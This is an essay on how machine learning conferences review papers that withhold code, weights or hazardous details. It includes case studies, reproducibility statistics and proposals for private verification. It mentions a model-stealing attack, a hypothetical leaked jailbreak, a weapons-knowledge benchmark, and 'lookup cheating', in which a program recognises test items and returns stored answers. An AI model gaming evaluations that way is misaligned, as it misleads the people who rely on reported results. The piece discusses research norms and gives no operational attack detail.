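Research teams that release code may differ from other teams in ways that affect their chances of acceptance. An invented conference with 1,000 submissions shows how much this can distort the comparison. Strong teams write 400 of the papers, and 40% of those are accepted. Other teams write 600, and 15% of those are accepted. Releasing code doesn't change either rate, but strong teams release it for 70% of their papers and other teams for 30%.

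| | Papers with code | Accepted | Papers without code | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teams | 280 | 112 | 120 | 48 |
| Other teams | 180 | 27 | 420 | 63 |
| All | 460 | 139 (30%) | 540 | 111 (21%) |

The acceptance rate is nearly ten percentage points higher for papers with code, a larger gap than at ICML 2019, although no reviewer at this conference considers code. A strong team that withheld its code would still have a 40% chance of acceptance.

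Magnusson and colleagues found that 21% of a large group of NLP submissions without code also left out the hardware, running time and model size, and that nearly 20% of submissions without code did not explain how they measured their results. Some of these authors were probably careless, and reviewers had good reason to mark them down. A team that withholds one dangerous program but documents everything else has little in common with those authors.

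The distortion can also hide a real penalty. Suppose that strong teams are mostly companies that release code for only 30% of their papers, while other teams release it for 60%. Suppose also that withholding code lowers a strong team's chance of acceptance from 40% to 30%, and another team's from 15% to 10%. Overall, 21.3% of papers with code and 20.8% of papers without it are accepted. The rates are almost identical, even though withholding code lowered every team's chances. The small gap at the NLP conferences therefore doesn't prove that authors there could withhold code without hurting their chances.

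Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing papers on similar topics from similar teams, but they can't measure everything that makes a paper good. Pineau and colleagues made the same point about their checklist data. Many "yes" answers went with higher acceptance rates, but they warned that a paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations might explain the pattern.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. A conference could take papers submitted with code, hide the code from a random half of each paper's reviewers, and compare the scores. Because both groups would be judging the same papers, differences between teams would not bias the comparison. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, and this year's tests how reviewers use language models. To test the effect of safety reasons, a conference could tell some reviewers that the code is missing because it is dangerous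 and others that it is missing because it is proprietary.

### The missing evidence on safety

None of these studies isolates papers whose authors withheld material for safety. They group authors who feared misuse with those who ran out of time, whose employers refused, or whose code did not work. They also measure mainly code release and, to a lesser extent, data release. They do not compare papers that leave out weights or redact part of the method with papers that include them. Redacting the method probably lowers scores more, because reviewers then have less of the paper to judge.

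Papers that withhold hazardous details could plausibly face a smaller or larger penalty than the average paper that releases less. A reviewer who would mark down a lazy author may excuse a careful one who gives a good reason. But the reviewer may also suspect an excuse, or decide that research too dangerous to share does not belong at the conference. Authors who expect a penalty may release everything or submit elsewhere, so the figures would not count them as having withheld anything.

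To study these papers, a researcher would need to know why the authors withheld material and what happened to the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones. NeurIPS and ICLR each make about half of that information public. NeurIPS publishes the checklists of accepted papers, on which authors explain their answers, but it publishes few rejected papers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat an analysis of ICLR data using the public NeurIPS reviews from 2024. The analysis was impossible because those reviews covered 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones, although NeurIPS rejects far more papers than it accepts.

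ICLR publishes its rejected papers but does not require authors to explain why they withhold code. To study how reviewers treat papers that withhold code for safety reasons, a researcher would have to search thousands of optional ethics and reproducibility statements for mentions of safety, and would miss authors who did not state their reason. NeurIPS could study this more easily using its own records. Confidentiality need not prevent such a study, since the organisers of the NLP conferences gave Magnusson and colleagues anonymous data on rejected papers.

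### Public reviewing at ICLR

ICLR's openness is a problem for authors with hazardous material, because the code they attach or link to becomes public even if the paper is rejected. Under its 2027 guidelines, ICLR treats all submissions as a permanent part of the scientific record and does not let authors delete them.

Authors can show reviewers code privately only by linking to it in a comment restricted to reviewers and area chairs. The authors control the linked repository and can take it down after the decision, but someone may have kept a copy.

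For the 2027 conference, the discussion in which authors could post a restricted comment opened on 29 October, the day the reviews came out, so reviewers had already scored the paper without seeing the code. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers of ICLR 2025 papers left 75% of their scores unchanged after the authors' replies, and that the first score was among the strongest predictors of whether it would change. An author who shares code privately therefore has to change opinions that publicly attached code could have influenced from the start.

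Public reviews may also influence how reviewers treat a paper at its next conference. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey in which researchers favoured openness but worried about bias against their papers when resubmitted after rejection. If an ICLR reviewer complained that the authors were hiding their code, a reviewer at another conference could find the complaint. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews, but they could still come across one.

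Public reviewing also benefits authors. The same study used language models to grade one review for each accepted paper at ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The ICLR reviews contained fewer incorrect claims and were more complete, while the NeurIPS reviews supported their claims slightly better. Authors with a good reason for withholding code may welcome public reviews because readers can see whether a reviewer ignored that reason, even if the reviewer is anonymous.

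### A hazardous detail noticed after the deadline

An invented case shows how little an ICLR author can do about a mistake. On 16 September, the deadline for the 2027 conference, a doctoral student submits a paper that describes a new jailbreak in general terms and redacts its exact wording. Four days later, she notices that a screenshot in the appendix shows one complete attack, which still works on several popular chatbots.

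Her first thought is to replace the file. ICLR allows no changes between the deadline and the release of the reviews, "no matter how small", and asks authors not to email about it. The guidelines contain no exception for dangerous content.

She could withdraw the paper, but the deadline has passed, so it would move to a public section for withdrawn submissions instead of being deleted. ICLR would also reveal her name immediately. She would lose her chance of publication, and the screenshot would remain online.

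She could also wait until 29 October, when authors may upload revised versions, and remove the screenshot then. That would hide it only from people who read just the latest version, because OpenReview keeps earlier versions of papers and supplementary files public, as Kargaran and colleagues note. ICLR also runs a program that compares each revision with the original submission, which would show exactly what she had removed.

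Her best option is to write privately to the chairs at once. ICLR tells authors to raise possible violations of its code of ethics in a private message to their area chair, and a working attack in a public file arguably qualifies. The chairs might be able to have the file hidden, although ICLR does not promise this. Speed matters because ICLR gives no exact date for making submissions public. They were public by 29 October at the latest, when anyone with an account could comment on them, so a message on 20 September might arrive before many outsiders had seen the paper. She should not describe the problem in a public comment, since that would direct readers to the screenshot.

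Whatever the chairs decide, she should also warn the companies that run the chatbots. They may be able to block the attack before anyone finds it.

If she had sent the paper to NeurIPS, the same mistake would have been much less serious. NeurIPS does not accept revised papers during review either, but it keeps submissions confidential, and she could have withdrawn at any point. If NeurIPS had rejected the paper, it would have stayed private unless she chose to publish it within two weeks of the decision. If NeurIPS had accepted it, she could have removed the screenshot from the camera-ready version.

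That last remedy would not work at ICML, because the conference also publishes the original manuscript of every accepted paper. ICML used to be more protective of code. In 2019, Chaudhuri and Salakhutdinov told reviewers to delete submitted code after review, and they let authors update it before publication.

Even at NeurIPS, the student would have to be careful about what she wrote to her reviewers. If one of them asked for the exact wording of the attack, she included it in her reply, and the paper was accepted, the wording would become public along with the reviews.

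## What happened to papers whose authors withheld material for safety reasons

The score data does not separate authors who feared misuse from authors who simply did not share their code, but individual papers provide some evidence. Between 2020 and 2024, machine learning conferences accepted at least six well-known papers whose authors withheld something partly or wholly because of possible misuse, and three of the six won awards.

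| Paper | Conference | What the authors withheld | Reasons for withholding it | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI | NeurIPS 2020 | Weights | Revenue, the cost of running the model, misuse | Best paper |
| Imagen, an image generator from Google | NeurIPS 2022 | Code, weights and a public demo | Misuse, social bias | Outstanding paper |
| Phenaki, a video generator from Google | ICLR 2023 | Code, weights, data and a demo | Fake videos, bias, offensive training images, copyright | None |
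| Voicebox, a speech generator from Meta | NeurIPS 2023 | Code and weights | Misuse | None |
| WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge from the Center for AI Safety and others | ICML 2024 | The most sensitive questions | Help to people seeking weapons | None |
| *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, an attack from Google DeepMind and others | ICML 2024 | A figure for the internal size of an OpenAI model | A request from OpenAI | Best paper |

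All six papers explain how their main method works. None of them tests the hardest case, in which an author redacts the recipe itself.

### GPT-3 and the cost of checking it

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI had by then published in full. OpenAI later recalled facing the question of release again with the much more capable GPT-3. It kept the weights private and offered access through an API, which lets other people's programs send text to the model and receive its reply.

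OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its model instead of releasing the weights. The revenue would pay for its research, and few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves. The last reason was safety, since OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the service but not people who had the weights.

In the reviews NeurIPS published for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), none of the four reviewers mentioned the missing model weights. Three answered "yes" to the question on reproducibility. The fourth answered "no" because almost nobody outside the large industry laboratories could afford to repeat the training, but added that this was not necessarily a weakness. In the meta-review, the area chair listed poor reproducibility as a limitation and attributed it to the "massive compute" that training required.

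Releasing the weights would have eased that limitation, because other researchers could then have tested the model without training it. Running GPT-3 was also expensive, but a university group could probably have rented the hardware for a few days. The reviewers seem to have thought of reproduction only as retraining the model, so they saw the obstacle as the cost of training rather than OpenAI's decision not to release the weights.

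The reviewers also depended heavily on the authors' candour. A bug had let some test questions into GPT-3's training data, which the authors disclosed in an appendix, and they built cleaned test sets. One reviewer praised them for explaining the problem, while another wanted it discussed in the main text. The reviewers did not have the training data, so they could not have searched it for the leak themselves.

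All four reviewers praised the discussion of the model's wider effects. The area chair noted that a large language model could attract "malicious actors" but thought the paper had dealt with this thoroughly. The awards committee then read the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, cut them to nine and chose three winners. Its published criteria included reproducibility (NeurIPS, 2020). The committee did not mention reproducibility when it explained why it chose GPT-3, but it commended the paper's account of its broader impact as a possible example for other researchers.

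This is decent evidence that being frank about misuse can help a paper, as NeurIPS tells reviewers it should. It is weaker evidence that reviewers accept safety as a reason for withholding, because nobody in the published discussion weighed that reason. Few outsiders can have checked the results by then, since in September 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme and was starting with "a very limited number" of researchers.

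### Imagen and Phenaki

Google announced Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in May 2022. Google Research said on the project's website that the risk of misuse raised concerns about releasing code and demos. It also said that part of Imagen had been trained on unfiltered web text and might have absorbed harmful stereotypes, so Google would not open it to the public "without further safeguards in place", as 9to5Google reported.

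Saharia, Chan and colleagues were much more open about the method in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They give the sizes of Imagen's three models, the number of training steps and the number of processors. They also published DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts that others could use to test their own models. But nobody else could reproduce the training data, because about 460 million of the 860 million captioned images came from Google's internal collections. The rest came from LAION-400M, a public dataset.

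Phil Wang, an independent programmer, wrote open code for Imagen from the paper and later did the same for Phenaki. His code did not give anyone Google's models, because it came without comparable training. But in August 2022, three months after Google announced Imagen, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Anyone could use it to make fake pictures, so Google's decision to withhold Imagen did little to prevent them.

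The missing code did not stop the NeurIPS awards committee from honouring Imagen. Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, quote the committee's reasons: the quality of the results, their interest to a broad audience and the way the system combines a separately trained language model with an image generator. The committee did not mention release in Imagen's case, but it did for ProcTHOR, which won the same award and generates simulated surroundings for training AI agents. It noted that ProcTHOR's code would be open and called it a valuable asset.

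Phenaki makes videos from a series of written prompts. Villegas, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Phenaki*, used an ethics statement at the end of the paper to explain why they were withholding the models, code, data and demo. They gave several reasons:

- People could use Phenaki to make and spread fake videos, including videos of someone who had not consented.
- Its training data contained social biases, which the model might repeat.
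- LAION-400M, which they had used in training, included violent and pornographic images.
- Some of the training images might be under copyright, so they took "a conservative stance" and kept the trained weights.

Copyright and offensive images are grounds for withholding the data and perhaps the weights, but not the code, which contains no images. Only the fear of fake videos explains why the authors withheld the code, though they wrote that Phenaki's videos could still be told from real ones. LAION-400M also made up only a tenth of the training mix for the model they showed, and they were already training a new version on cleaner data.

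Villegas and colleagues said they planned to learn more about filtering the data, prompts and output, and to measure the model's biases, before any release. That is more than most authors offer, although they set no date and didn't say what level of bias would be low enough.

There was no standard test for video generators, so the Phenaki researchers ran prompts from the public demo of a rival, CogVideo, and admitted that they could not tell how representative those prompts were. Because Google withheld Phenaki, anyone who wants to compare a new video generator with it is in a worse position, with only the scores in the paper and the samples that Google chose to show.

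### Voicebox and its rival

Voicebox can read text aloud in a person's voice from a sample of about three seconds. Meta kept the model and code private "because of the potential risks of misuse", according to a statement quoted by The Independent. The newspaper noted that Meta did not name specific harms, though scam calls in a familiar voice are an obvious one.

NeurIPS accepted *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) for its main track in 2023. The paper reports that a speech recognition program mistranscribed 1.9% of the words in Voicebox's speech, compared with 5.9% for Microsoft's VALL-E, and that Voicebox was up to 20 times faster. Microsoft had not released VALL-E either. Meta's researchers obtained one of VALL-E's scores through private correspondence. For the speed comparison, they wrote their own version of VALL-E, which its developers confirmed was faster than the original.

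Two large companies can evidently check each other's claims this way. A doctoral student with a rival method may not get a reply, and readers have to trust what the companies told each other.

To help defenders, the paper shows that a classifier can tell Voicebox's speech from real recordings. It also thanks Joelle Pineau, who had led the NeurIPS reproducibility programme in 2019, for supporting the project, so an advocate of open code can evidently support a project that withholds it.

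### Two papers that left out very little

Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure how much a language model knows that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. They removed sensitive questions and published the remaining 3,668 multiple-choice questions, along with a method for making a model forget such knowledge.

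WMDP tests knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, so its questions could be published as the paper's main contribution. This avoids the difficulty of the invented virus benchmark, whose 850 most useful questions were too dangerous to publish. However, it means that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. A model may do well on the questions and still be of little help to someone building a weapon, and a model that has forgotten the answers may still know some of the hazardous material that was left out.

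*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, shows that outsiders could recover confidential details of commercial language models. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before trying the attack on its models, confirmed the results with the company and deleted the data they obtained. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. At OpenAI's request, the paper leaves out the internal size the researchers found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it gives the sizes of two older models.

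The researchers gave the vulnerable companies time to respond before publishing the method, which is ordinary practice in computer security. They withheld one number that readers did not need in order to judge the attack, and OpenAI's confirmation gave readers some assurance that this number was right.

Neither paper required reviewers to accept a serious gap. Both are good examples of how to withhold little, but their success is almost no evidence of how a paper that has to withhold a lot would fare.

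### LAION-5B, an award for openness

NeurIPS also honoured LAION-5B at the conference where Imagen won its award. The dataset, from a non-profit group in Germany, lists 5.85 billion images on the web with their captions. Agarwal and colleagues explain that no dataset of this size had been openly available, and that its makers hoped to open up research that only large companies could otherwise afford. The makers also supplied scores to help users filter out pornographic and toxic content.

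In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. It had found more than 3,000 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024, it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

Villegas and colleagues cite an earlier warning, a 2021 study by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe that found violent and pornographic material in LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. But a reviewer could not have checked every image in LAION-5B, which would take 185 years at one image per second, day and night. When LAION withdrew the list, people who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

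LAION-5B supports caution about release, because the harm came to light more than a year later and nobody could fully undo it. It also supports openness, since Stanford researchers found the images because the dataset was public, while outsiders can't search the 460 million pairs in Google's internal collections. Controlled access before full release might have provided some of the benefits of both, if the people given access had known what to look for.

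### AlphaFold 3 and the protest at *Nature*

Science journals have stricter rules on code than most machine learning conferences, so an exception attracts more attention. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a program from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. *Nature* normally expects authors to make such code available, but this paper came instead with pseudocode and a free website that limited how many predictions users could run each day and did not let them test most possible new drugs.

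More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter protesting that they could neither check nor build on the work, and that *Nature* had not applied its own policy. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code during review and never received it.

The editors replied that their policy allows exceptions and that they consider many factors, including biosecurity. In an editorial, they added that companies fund much of the world's research and that rejecting such work would leave more of it unpublished. Google DeepMind had promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and did so in November 2024. Academic researchers could also apply for the weights. By then, other groups had built similar programs, and some had released theirs.

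The terms of the final release suggest that commercial interests mattered more than biosecurity. They exclude companies, which might compete with Isomorphic Labs in designing drugs, but a dangerous person with a university post could still apply. *Nature*'s explanation mixed the two concerns, so readers could not easily tell what evidence would have changed the editors' minds.

Biologists all over the world relied on the previous version of AlphaFold and wanted to use the new one, so they noticed at once that the code was missing. Their protest probably hastened its release. Few papers at machine learning conferences have that many readers waiting for the code, so an author who withholds it without good reason will seldom get complaints from a thousand people.

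### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS began sending papers to ethics reviewers in 2020, the year it honoured GPT-3. According to that year's programme chairs, they reviewed 13 papers with strong technical reviews, out of more than 9,000 submissions. The chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some had to expand their discussion of risks, and others had to remove a problematic dataset. Of the required changes the chairs describe, removing a dataset comes closest to releasing less.

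NeurIPS's current procedure, set out in its 2026 handbook, begins when an ordinary reviewer or an area chair flags a paper. The review form lists eight kinds of concern for which a reviewer can ask for expert help, including "safety and security" and "deception and harassment". By flagging a paper, the reviewer indicates that the concern would justify rejection if it proved correct.

An ethics reviewer then comments on the paper. The authors can read the comments and reply, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair take them into account. Ethics reviewers can point out breaches of the code of ethics and suggest remedies, such as safeguards on a model that people could easily misuse, but only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

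NeurIPS does not accept research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal, and reviewers can report such a paper to the area chair without asking for an ethics review. If a paper doesn't discuss how people could misuse its method, reviewers may choose either to ask for a revision in the camera-ready version or to recommend rejection and encourage the authors to try another conference.

The ethics review procedure deals with papers that may do harm, and none of the eight concerns on the form covers a paper that releases too little. Suppose an author redacts part of an attack and a reviewer complains that the paper is incomplete. An ethics reviewer could tell the area chair whether the redaction was reasonable, but will see the paper only if somebody flags it as a possible danger. Reviewers have less reason to flag a paper whose author has removed the danger, and the handbook gives authors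 no way to request an ethics review. Ethics reviewers, who are best placed to support a careful author, may therefore never hear of the case.

### Research ethics committees at security conferences

Security conferences set up comparable bodies about two years after NeurIPS. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces their history through 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences, 37 review forms and interviews with 20 researchers. In the 2000s, a security conference's programme committee could still meet in one room and raise ethical worries about a paper before voting on it, but this stopped working as submissions grew.

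The final push for research ethics committees came from a scandal over a paper that IEEE S&P accepted in 2021. University of Minnesota researchers had deliberately submitted flawed changes to Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether its maintainers would notice, without asking for their consent. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security introduced committees the following year, and NDSS, another of the four, now has one. The fourth, ACM CCS, leaves ethics review to the senior researchers who run each subject track.

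The committees work much like ethics review at NeurIPS, and they too can only advise. One or two members read a flagged paper, question the authors through the submission system and make a recommendation. The programme chairs decide, and they can also publish a paper with a statement of their ethical concerns attached, an option the NeurIPS handbook does not mention.

The more important difference is who sits on the committees. The first committee at USENIX Security had 15 experienced members of the programme committee, chosen for their knowledge of different research fields. They can usually tell how dangerous an exploit is and whether a vendor has had enough time to fix it. A similar committee would be well suited to judging redacted attacks on AI systems, but less suited to judging a paper on biological viruses.

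Their questions often concern harm done during the research, such as experiments on people who have not agreed to take part. The researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed also counted harm from publishing results, such as revealing an unknown flaw. Withholding details can reduce only the harm from publication. Redacting the Minnesota researchers' paper, for example, would not have made their experiment more acceptable to the Linux maintainers.

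Ethics rules at security conferences can also turn into paperwork. USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, which surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. These were presumably desk rejections, since the conference turns down far more papers than that overall. Several interviewees warned that too many rules would lead authors to have a language model write the section instead of thinking about the problem. Conferences that required a safety statement from every author who withholds something could expect the same problems.

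Hantke and colleagues caution that people who care about ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed. They also interviewed only researchers who had published at these conferences or helped run them, so they missed anyone who had stayed away for ethical reasons.

### Papers missing from the record

The six accepted papers are a poor sample because rejected papers are hard to find. NeurIPS explained in 2021 that it publishes rejected papers only if their authors agree, to spare junior researchers discouraging public criticism while still letting authors expose a bad review. An author who believes a reviewer punished a careful redaction can therefore make the rejected paper public, but an author whose paper was too dangerous to publish has good reason to keep it private.

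Looking only at published papers can mislead an outsider about how often redacted papers are accepted. Suppose 50 authors each redact a dangerous method and submit their papers to NeurIPS, which accepts five. If the other 45 authors never publish theirs, an outsider will find only the five accepted papers. The outsider would find the same if NeurIPS had received only five redacted papers and accepted them all.

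ICLR publishes rejected papers along with their reviews, so a reader could check whether a reviewer complained about missing code, but could seldom tell whether the complaint decided the outcome.

Most of the six papers also had advantages that few others have. Newspapers had written about GPT-3 before NeurIPS made its decision, and one reviewer complained about the "huge media highlights", so the reviewers could easily have guessed who wrote it. Another reviewer promised to fight for the paper. Imagen's pictures were striking enough to show anyone that the system worked. Reviewers can overlook a lot in a paper like that. An unknown author with a modest improvement to a jailbreak has no public demonstration or famous employer, and may need reviewers to trust a result they cannot see.

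The prizes are weaker evidence than they seem of how reviewers treat withheld material. Awards committees choose from papers that reviewers have already scored highly, so a paper that lost points for withholding something would probably have dropped out before the committee met. In 2020, the committee read only the 30 highest-scoring submissions, which included the GPT-3 paper.

Large companies can also avoid peer review altogether, which a doctoral student who needs a publication to graduate cannot do. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report on its own website that left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. No area chair had to decide whether the report was complete enough to accept, and far more people read it than read most conference papers.

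## How far a result can be checked without public release

OpenAI could publish its GPT-4 report with so little detail because it didn't need anyone's approval. Authors who submit to a conference need its approval, so they have to offer some evidence that their results are real. If outsiders could check those results while the hazardous material stayed private, supporters of compulsory release and supporters of withholding would have much less to argue about. How much a private check must provide depends on what readers now get from public code.

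### What public code adds

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, even when they had released it. He counted a paper as reproduced if his version confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%). His success rate did not differ significantly between papers with and without released code, so releasing code does not seem to be a sign of a well-described method.

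People often quote two other figures from Raff's study, which cover only the 50 papers whose authors he contacted. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors did not (4%). The authors' help probably mattered, but Pineau and colleagues point out that authors may have been more willing to help if they knew their results would hold up. They add that large replication studies in other fields found no similar improvement when the original authors took part. Raff reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he never contacted (68%), so the 50 were probably harder cases to begin with.

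Raff worked alone over several years and chose papers relevant to his own software library. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) argue that his 63.5% reproduction rate is probably too high for the whole field, because each method he implemented made the next one easier.

For a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, researchers selected 30 of the most cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They ran the original code if it had been released and otherwise wrote their own.

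| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The team at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data, against 33% of those with data only. This is the best direct evidence that code helps, but the sample is tiny. If code made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The team also counted generously. It completed all the experiments for only three papers, and it counted one paper with code as reproduced after completing only one of its ten experiments.

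The two studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. Raff measured whether a skilled person with plenty of time could rebuild a method from its description, while Gundersen and colleagues measured what a small team could reproduce in a week with whatever materials the authors had provided. Code saves a great deal of time, so a reader with only a week may not be able to reproduce a result without it.

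Gundersen and colleagues found that messy or incomplete code hardly mattered as long as they could read it, but poor descriptions of data mattered a lot. They could not reproduce any of the five papers whose dataset differed from the version online, or any of the four whose authors did not explain how they had divided the data for training and testing. An author who withholds a program can still document the data thoroughly. Another option for hazardous code is to release a compiled program, which people can run but not read, though the team could not reproduce either of the two papers that came with one.

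Even when all of a paper's code and data are available, others often fail to reproduce it fully. *CORE-Bench* (2024) examined reports from the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge and found 28 attempts on such papers. In 10 of these, the volunteers reproduced the paper only partly.

Released code also stops working. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes a study by Jelena Mirkovic, Qishen Sam Liang and David Balenson of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. They took 97 artifacts that evaluators at two security and privacy conferences had already used to reproduce the papers' results, and tried to install and run each one in about an hour without contacting the authors.

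| Stage | Artifacts left |
|---|---|
| Evaluators had reproduced the results | 97 |
| Still online and complete | 85 |
| Needed no unusual hardware or software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Took less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

An hour is a strict limit, and the 23 artifacts with special requirements might have run on the right machine. Still, three artifacts that had worked for the evaluators no longer worked four months later. Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", which other researchers would keep updating after publication while an archive preserved the original. Withheld code becomes outdated just as fast, and the public cannot repair it, so whoever holds it would have to maintain it.

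Public code makes a result much easier to repeat, but a private check does not have to meet an ideal where anyone can easily rerun any paper.

### Five ways to check a result in private

| Arrangement | What it can confirm | Whom readers must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reviewers see the code | The code exists and fits the description | The reviewers, to look at it and keep it secret | Reviewers' time |
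| A committee runs the artifact | The artifact produces the reported results | The committee | Expert time, hardware and security |
| Outsiders query a hosted model | The model performs as reported on inputs that outsiders choose | The developer, to serve the same model to everyone | Running and monitoring the service |
| The authors release part and withhold the rest | The released part | The authors, about the rest | Separating and documenting the material |
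| A third party grants access | Potentially everything, for approved researchers | The third party and everyone it approves | Vetting and storage for many years |

Authors can combine these options. The team with the patch-reading model, for example, could publish its scoring code, let a committee run the model, and host the model for vetted researchers.

### Showing the code only to reviewers

Having reviewers check code confidentially is the easiest arrangement to set up, and NeurIPS already has most of what it needs. Authors upload anonymous code, and reviewers must keep it confidential. But NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary files, and in 2019 they looked at the code in fewer than half of the cases where they said authors had provided it. Readers therefore cannot tell from a paper's acceptance whether anyone opened its code.

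Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a narrower check that would be compulsory. Authors would submit their training and testing logs, the model's outputs and the short program that scored them. A reviewer would compare the logs with the paper, run the scoring program and rate whether everything agreed. The conference would publish the rating. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring program took about five minutes, and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour.

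The scheme is attractive for hazardous work because researchers would not have to hand over the training code or the weights. It catches errors in scoring and in copying numbers into a table, but not forged outputs, and it can miss test data that leaked into training. Hicsonmez and colleagues also warn of "lookup cheating", in which a program recognises the test items and retrieves stored answers.

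Some papers have outputs that are hazardous in themselves. The patch-reading model's output file, for example, would contain 70 working attacks. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that some outputs are too sensitive to disclose, and would let authors leave material out if reviewers accept their justification. The patch-reading team would need that exemption, because under the proposal the conference would also publish the logs and results afterwards. The team could still submit its training logs, which would be some evidence that the experiment took place.

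### Letting a committee run the artifact

USENIX Security's artifact evaluation committee can already test material that the public never sees. A machine learning conference could do the same after accepting a paper. The authors would give a few committee members access to the model on an isolated computer. The members would run the main experiment, and the conference would publish their findings.

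The committee would learn more by using its own test cases. If it reran the patch-reading model on the original 100 patches, it would probably get 70 successes again, even if the model had seen attacks on those patches in training. On 20 new patches of similar difficulty, a true success rate of 70% would produce about 14 successes, and nine or fewer less than 2% of the time. If the committee saw nine or fewer, it would have good reason to doubt the claim. This check could expose a large exaggeration in a day or two of work.

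Readers still have to trust the committee's competence and honesty, and they cannot ask questions the committee did not think of. Its members also become a security risk. To reduce both problems, Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a secure server, run by an independent organisation, to which authors upload code, data and weights. The server runs the experiment and writes a report, while a language model searches the code for tricks such as hard-coded answers. The researchers think such a server is unlikely in the near future because it would be expensive and complicated to run.

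A simpler form may suit hazardous data. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* discusses "code only access", in which researchers submit a program to run on a dataset they never see. For the invented virus benchmark, a trusted host would keep the 850 dangerous questions, run other people's models on them and return only the total scores. Other researchers could then test models on the dangerous questions, which publishing only the 150 harmless ones would not allow. But this works only for models the host can run itself. To test a commercial model, the host would have to send the questions to the company that runs it.

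### Letting outsiders query a hosted model

Outsiders who query a hosted model can try cases that the authors never considered, unlike a reviewer with a log file or a committee with a fixed script. But they cannot see the training data, and they have to assume that the developer has not changed the model since the paper without saying so. Naming a fixed version and promising to keep it available would make that assumption safer. The developer can also read the queries, which may bother a rival testing an unpublished idea.

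AlphaFold 3 shows how restrictions on access can limit checking. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), an open letter from scientists to *Nature*, objected that the server allowed only ten predictions a day. Users also could not test the model on new drug-like molecules, although the AlphaFold 3 paper presented this ability as one of its main advances. The scientists expected that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months, and doubted that anyone could fully validate a copy with so little access to the original.

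*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in a statement to Retraction Watch that pseudocode is one alternative that can support reproducibility when code is not open (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind*, 2024). The journal had shown the pseudocode to the reviewers, but Roland Dunbrack, the reviewer who had repeatedly asked for the code, evidently did not think it was enough. He told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that a cell biologist studying one or two proteins could get results from the server, but that researchers who develop such methods need to run large numbers of predictions (*AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*).

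A limit of ten queries a day makes small claims harder to check than large ones. One person could run the 20-patch test in two days. But if a paper claims a 72% success rate and its best rival achieves 70%, an outsider would need about 8,000 cases for each model to tell the two apart reliably, which would take more than two years at ten a day. Many machine learning papers claim improvements of about this size. A developer that restricts access for safety could give vetted testers a much higher limit and keep a low one for everyone else.

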